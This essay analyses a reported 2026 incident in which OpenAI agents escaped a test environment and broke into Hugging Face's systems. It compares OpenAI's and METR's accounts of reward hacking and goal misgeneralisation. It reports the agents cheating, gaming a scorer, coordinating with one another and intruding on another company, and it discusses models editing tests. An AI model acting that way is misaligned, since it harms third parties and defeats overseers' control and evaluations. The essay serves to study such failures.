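In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The published accounts differ on why the agents did this.

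OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks, a description that does not explain why the agents took them. According to Huckins (2026), in *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company's technical report concludes that training had inadvertently taught the models to cheat and to communicate with one another. Huckins says the agents were trying to find solutions to a test they were stuck on.

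METR's account emphasizes the scorer more. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), writes that the agents soon had a general way to cheat and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. An agent working on the scorer is seeking credit whether or not it has the answers to the test, which is a different aim from finding those answers.

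The two reports also rest on different evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, while its own report also covers events before and after. OpenAI is therefore better placed to say what training rewarded. But a commentary, *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, notes that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning, which makes it harder for outsiders to check claims about motive.

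### A wrong reward or another goal?

Gao and colleagues' experiments clearly show a model optimising a wrong reward, because they trained it on a known proxy and the gold score fell as the proxy score rose. The experiment with two constraints provides similarly direct evidence, because changing only the reward changed what the model learned.

The hacking rates are harder to interpret, because a model's behaviour in one of these tests depends on how its training generalised. The model normally isn't learning from its score during the test, so it is more like a trained Q-learner running its greedy policy in a new maze.

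Suppose two models train on programming tasks whose tests they can't alter, and only correct programs pass. One model tries to solve the task and the other tries to make the tests pass, but both earn the same reward. If they later get a task with editable tests, the first writes a program, while the second may edit the tests. The reward was right in every training episode, so the developers couldn't have prevented this by correcting it. They would have needed training tasks in which the two goals lead to different actions.

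This is closer to the Q-learner's feature fault. Through its weights, Pac-Man applied what it learned from one collision to every corridor on the board, whether or not it was relevant there. A language model also has to extend what it learned to new situations, and the reward it received may not determine how.

Some cases may have other explanations. A visible scoring function might lead the model to treat the score as what the user wants. METR raises a similar possibility, that seeing the function may have primed o3 to consider bypassing it.

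A developer with the training records could narrow down the cause of the cheating by checking whether similar cheating occurred in training and earned more reward than honest attempts. If it did, the reward was at fault. If it never occurred, the reward can't have reinforced it directly, even if the scoring code would have rewarded it. Outside evaluators usually see only the finished model, so they can measure how often it cheats but can't check this.

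OpenAI found that training taught its agents to cheat, which is evidence that the reward was faulty in that case. The finding doesn't establish why the agents broke into another company's systems, because training that rewards cheating could produce a model whose goal is a high score, one whose goal is to get the answers, or one that has simply learned to try every route it can find.
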